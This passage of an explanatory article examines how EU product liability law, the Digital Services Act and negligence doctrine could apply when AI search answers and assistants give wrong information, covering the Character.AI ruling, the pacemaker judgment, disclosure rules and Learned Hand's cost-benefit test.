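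It is more practical to distinguish a single answer from the system that produces it. In a 2025 case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida let the mother of a boy who had killed himself pursue product claims about defects in the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. A claimant might similarly use a wrong search answer about a drug as evidence of defective design, arguing that Google should have withheld the answer, added a warning or checked the dose against a medical database.

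### Europe's new product liability law

EU Directive 2024/2853 updates the rules that the court applied in *Krone*. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly includes software. Its introductory notes, which guide courts in interpreting it, mention operating systems and AI systems, whether installed or used online. A company can't escape liability by giving the software away. A major update can count as a new product, so a search engine that replaces its AI model could come under the new law even if the feature is older.

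The same notes state that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. They don't specify whether an AI answer is information or the result of running software. A company could argue that an overview with bad medical advice is no different from the horseradish column. An injured reader could reply that no author wrote the overview, and that the software caused the harm by running as designed. The second argument seems stronger when the complaint concerns a missing safeguard, but courts have not yet ruled on either argument under the new law.

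A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the general public expects, how the company presents the product, how people can reasonably be expected to use or misuse it, and any special needs of its intended users. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, so a notice that AI can make mistakes would not be enough on its own.

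This test gives some support to a stricter standard for built-in answers. A search engine's users include children and people who don't know they are reading AI, and a company with browsing data can foresee that few of them will open the sources. But a company can also foresee that people will ask an assistant they have chosen about symptoms and medicines, and an assistant presented as a health adviser may raise expectations further. Under the law, whether people chose to use the AI matters only through the expectations and uses that go with that choice.

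Even if a court treated an AI answer as a defective product, the directive would cover only some of the possible harm.

| Result of following or publishing a wrong answer | Covered |
|---|---|
| Injury from mixing bleach and vinegar | Yes |
| A psychological illness that a doctor recognizes | Yes |
| A ruined washing machine at home | Yes |
| Deleted family photos | Yes |
| Money sent to a fraudster | No |
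| Damage to a plumber's reputation | No |
| An hour wasted on a closed museum | No |

Even in Europe, the women allegedly defrauded by the false football player could not have recovered their money under these product liability rules, and the BBC could not have used them over Apple's false headline. An error limit based on product liability would therefore be strict for answers about medicines and household chemicals, but most everyday mistakes would fall under other laws or none at all.

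### Duties that grow with reach

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how companies manage risks, whether or not anyone has sued. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. To qualify, a service must average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission designated Google Search and Bing in April 2023.

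A designated company must assess its service's serious risks to public health, elections and fundamental rights every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must take reasonable and proportionate measures to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. The law sets no maximum error rate. A company that ignores a known danger can break the rules even if few of its answers are wrong, and many errors on harmless questions don't necessarily put it in breach.

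In line with the earlier arithmetic of scale, the Act requires large services to do more about risks but does not set them a lower numerical limit. It also affects built-in features sooner. An AI answer added to Google Search comes under the strictest rules on its first day, while a new assistant does not until it has enough users. This difference can disappear as an assistant grows. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation.

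Apple's notification summaries probably fall outside these duties, however many people see them. The Act covers services that transmit, store or help people find other people's content, and software that summarizes alerts on a user's own phone does none of these in the usual sense. The product that gives the people it describes the least choice may therefore have the lightest platform duties, although the operating system still counts as software under the product liability directive.

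In March 2024, the Commission asked Google Search and Bing how they were managing the risks of generative AI, including false answers. In September 2025, a group of German media and civil society organizations filed a complaint under the Act with Germany's digital regulator about AI Overviews. They objected to news sites losing visitors and to the risk of misinformation. No decision appears to have been published. PPC Land also reports that independent publishers complained to the Commission in June 2025 and that a formal investigation began in December, but both concern competition and the use of publishers' content.

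The EU's AI Act didn't help the Munich publishers either. The court held that the provisions in force gave them only the right to complain to a regulator, in addition to their ordinary right to sue.

### How an error rate could become evidence

Courts can take error rates into account without setting a general limit. In 2015, the EU Court of Justice ruled that if a group of pacemakers or implanted defibrillators has an abnormally high risk of failure, a court can treat every device in the group as defective, even one that has not failed. Patients depend on these devices to stay alive, so they are entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety. If a company knew that its AI was unusually unreliable on drug doses, an injured reader might make the same argument about all of its answers on doses.

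The new directive could give claimants access to such figures. Once an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company shows otherwise. A claimant could ask for the error rate on the subject in question, the confidence cut-off for showing an answer and any tests the company ran before launch.

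Negligence law comes closest to weighing harm against benefit. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a filter for answers about drug doses would cost $1 million a year, including the value of the right answers it withheld, and would prevent 200 injuries costing $20,000 each. It would prevent $4 million in losses, so leaving it out would be negligent whether the error rate was 5% or 0.05%. If a second filter cost another $1 million and prevented only ten such injuries, the company could leave it out under Hand's rule, even though some answers would still be wrong.

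The calculation would be the same for a built-in answer and an assistant that caused the same number of injuries. It would differ if the same filter prevented more injuries in one than in the other, for example because readers of built-in answers were less likely to realize they should check a dose.
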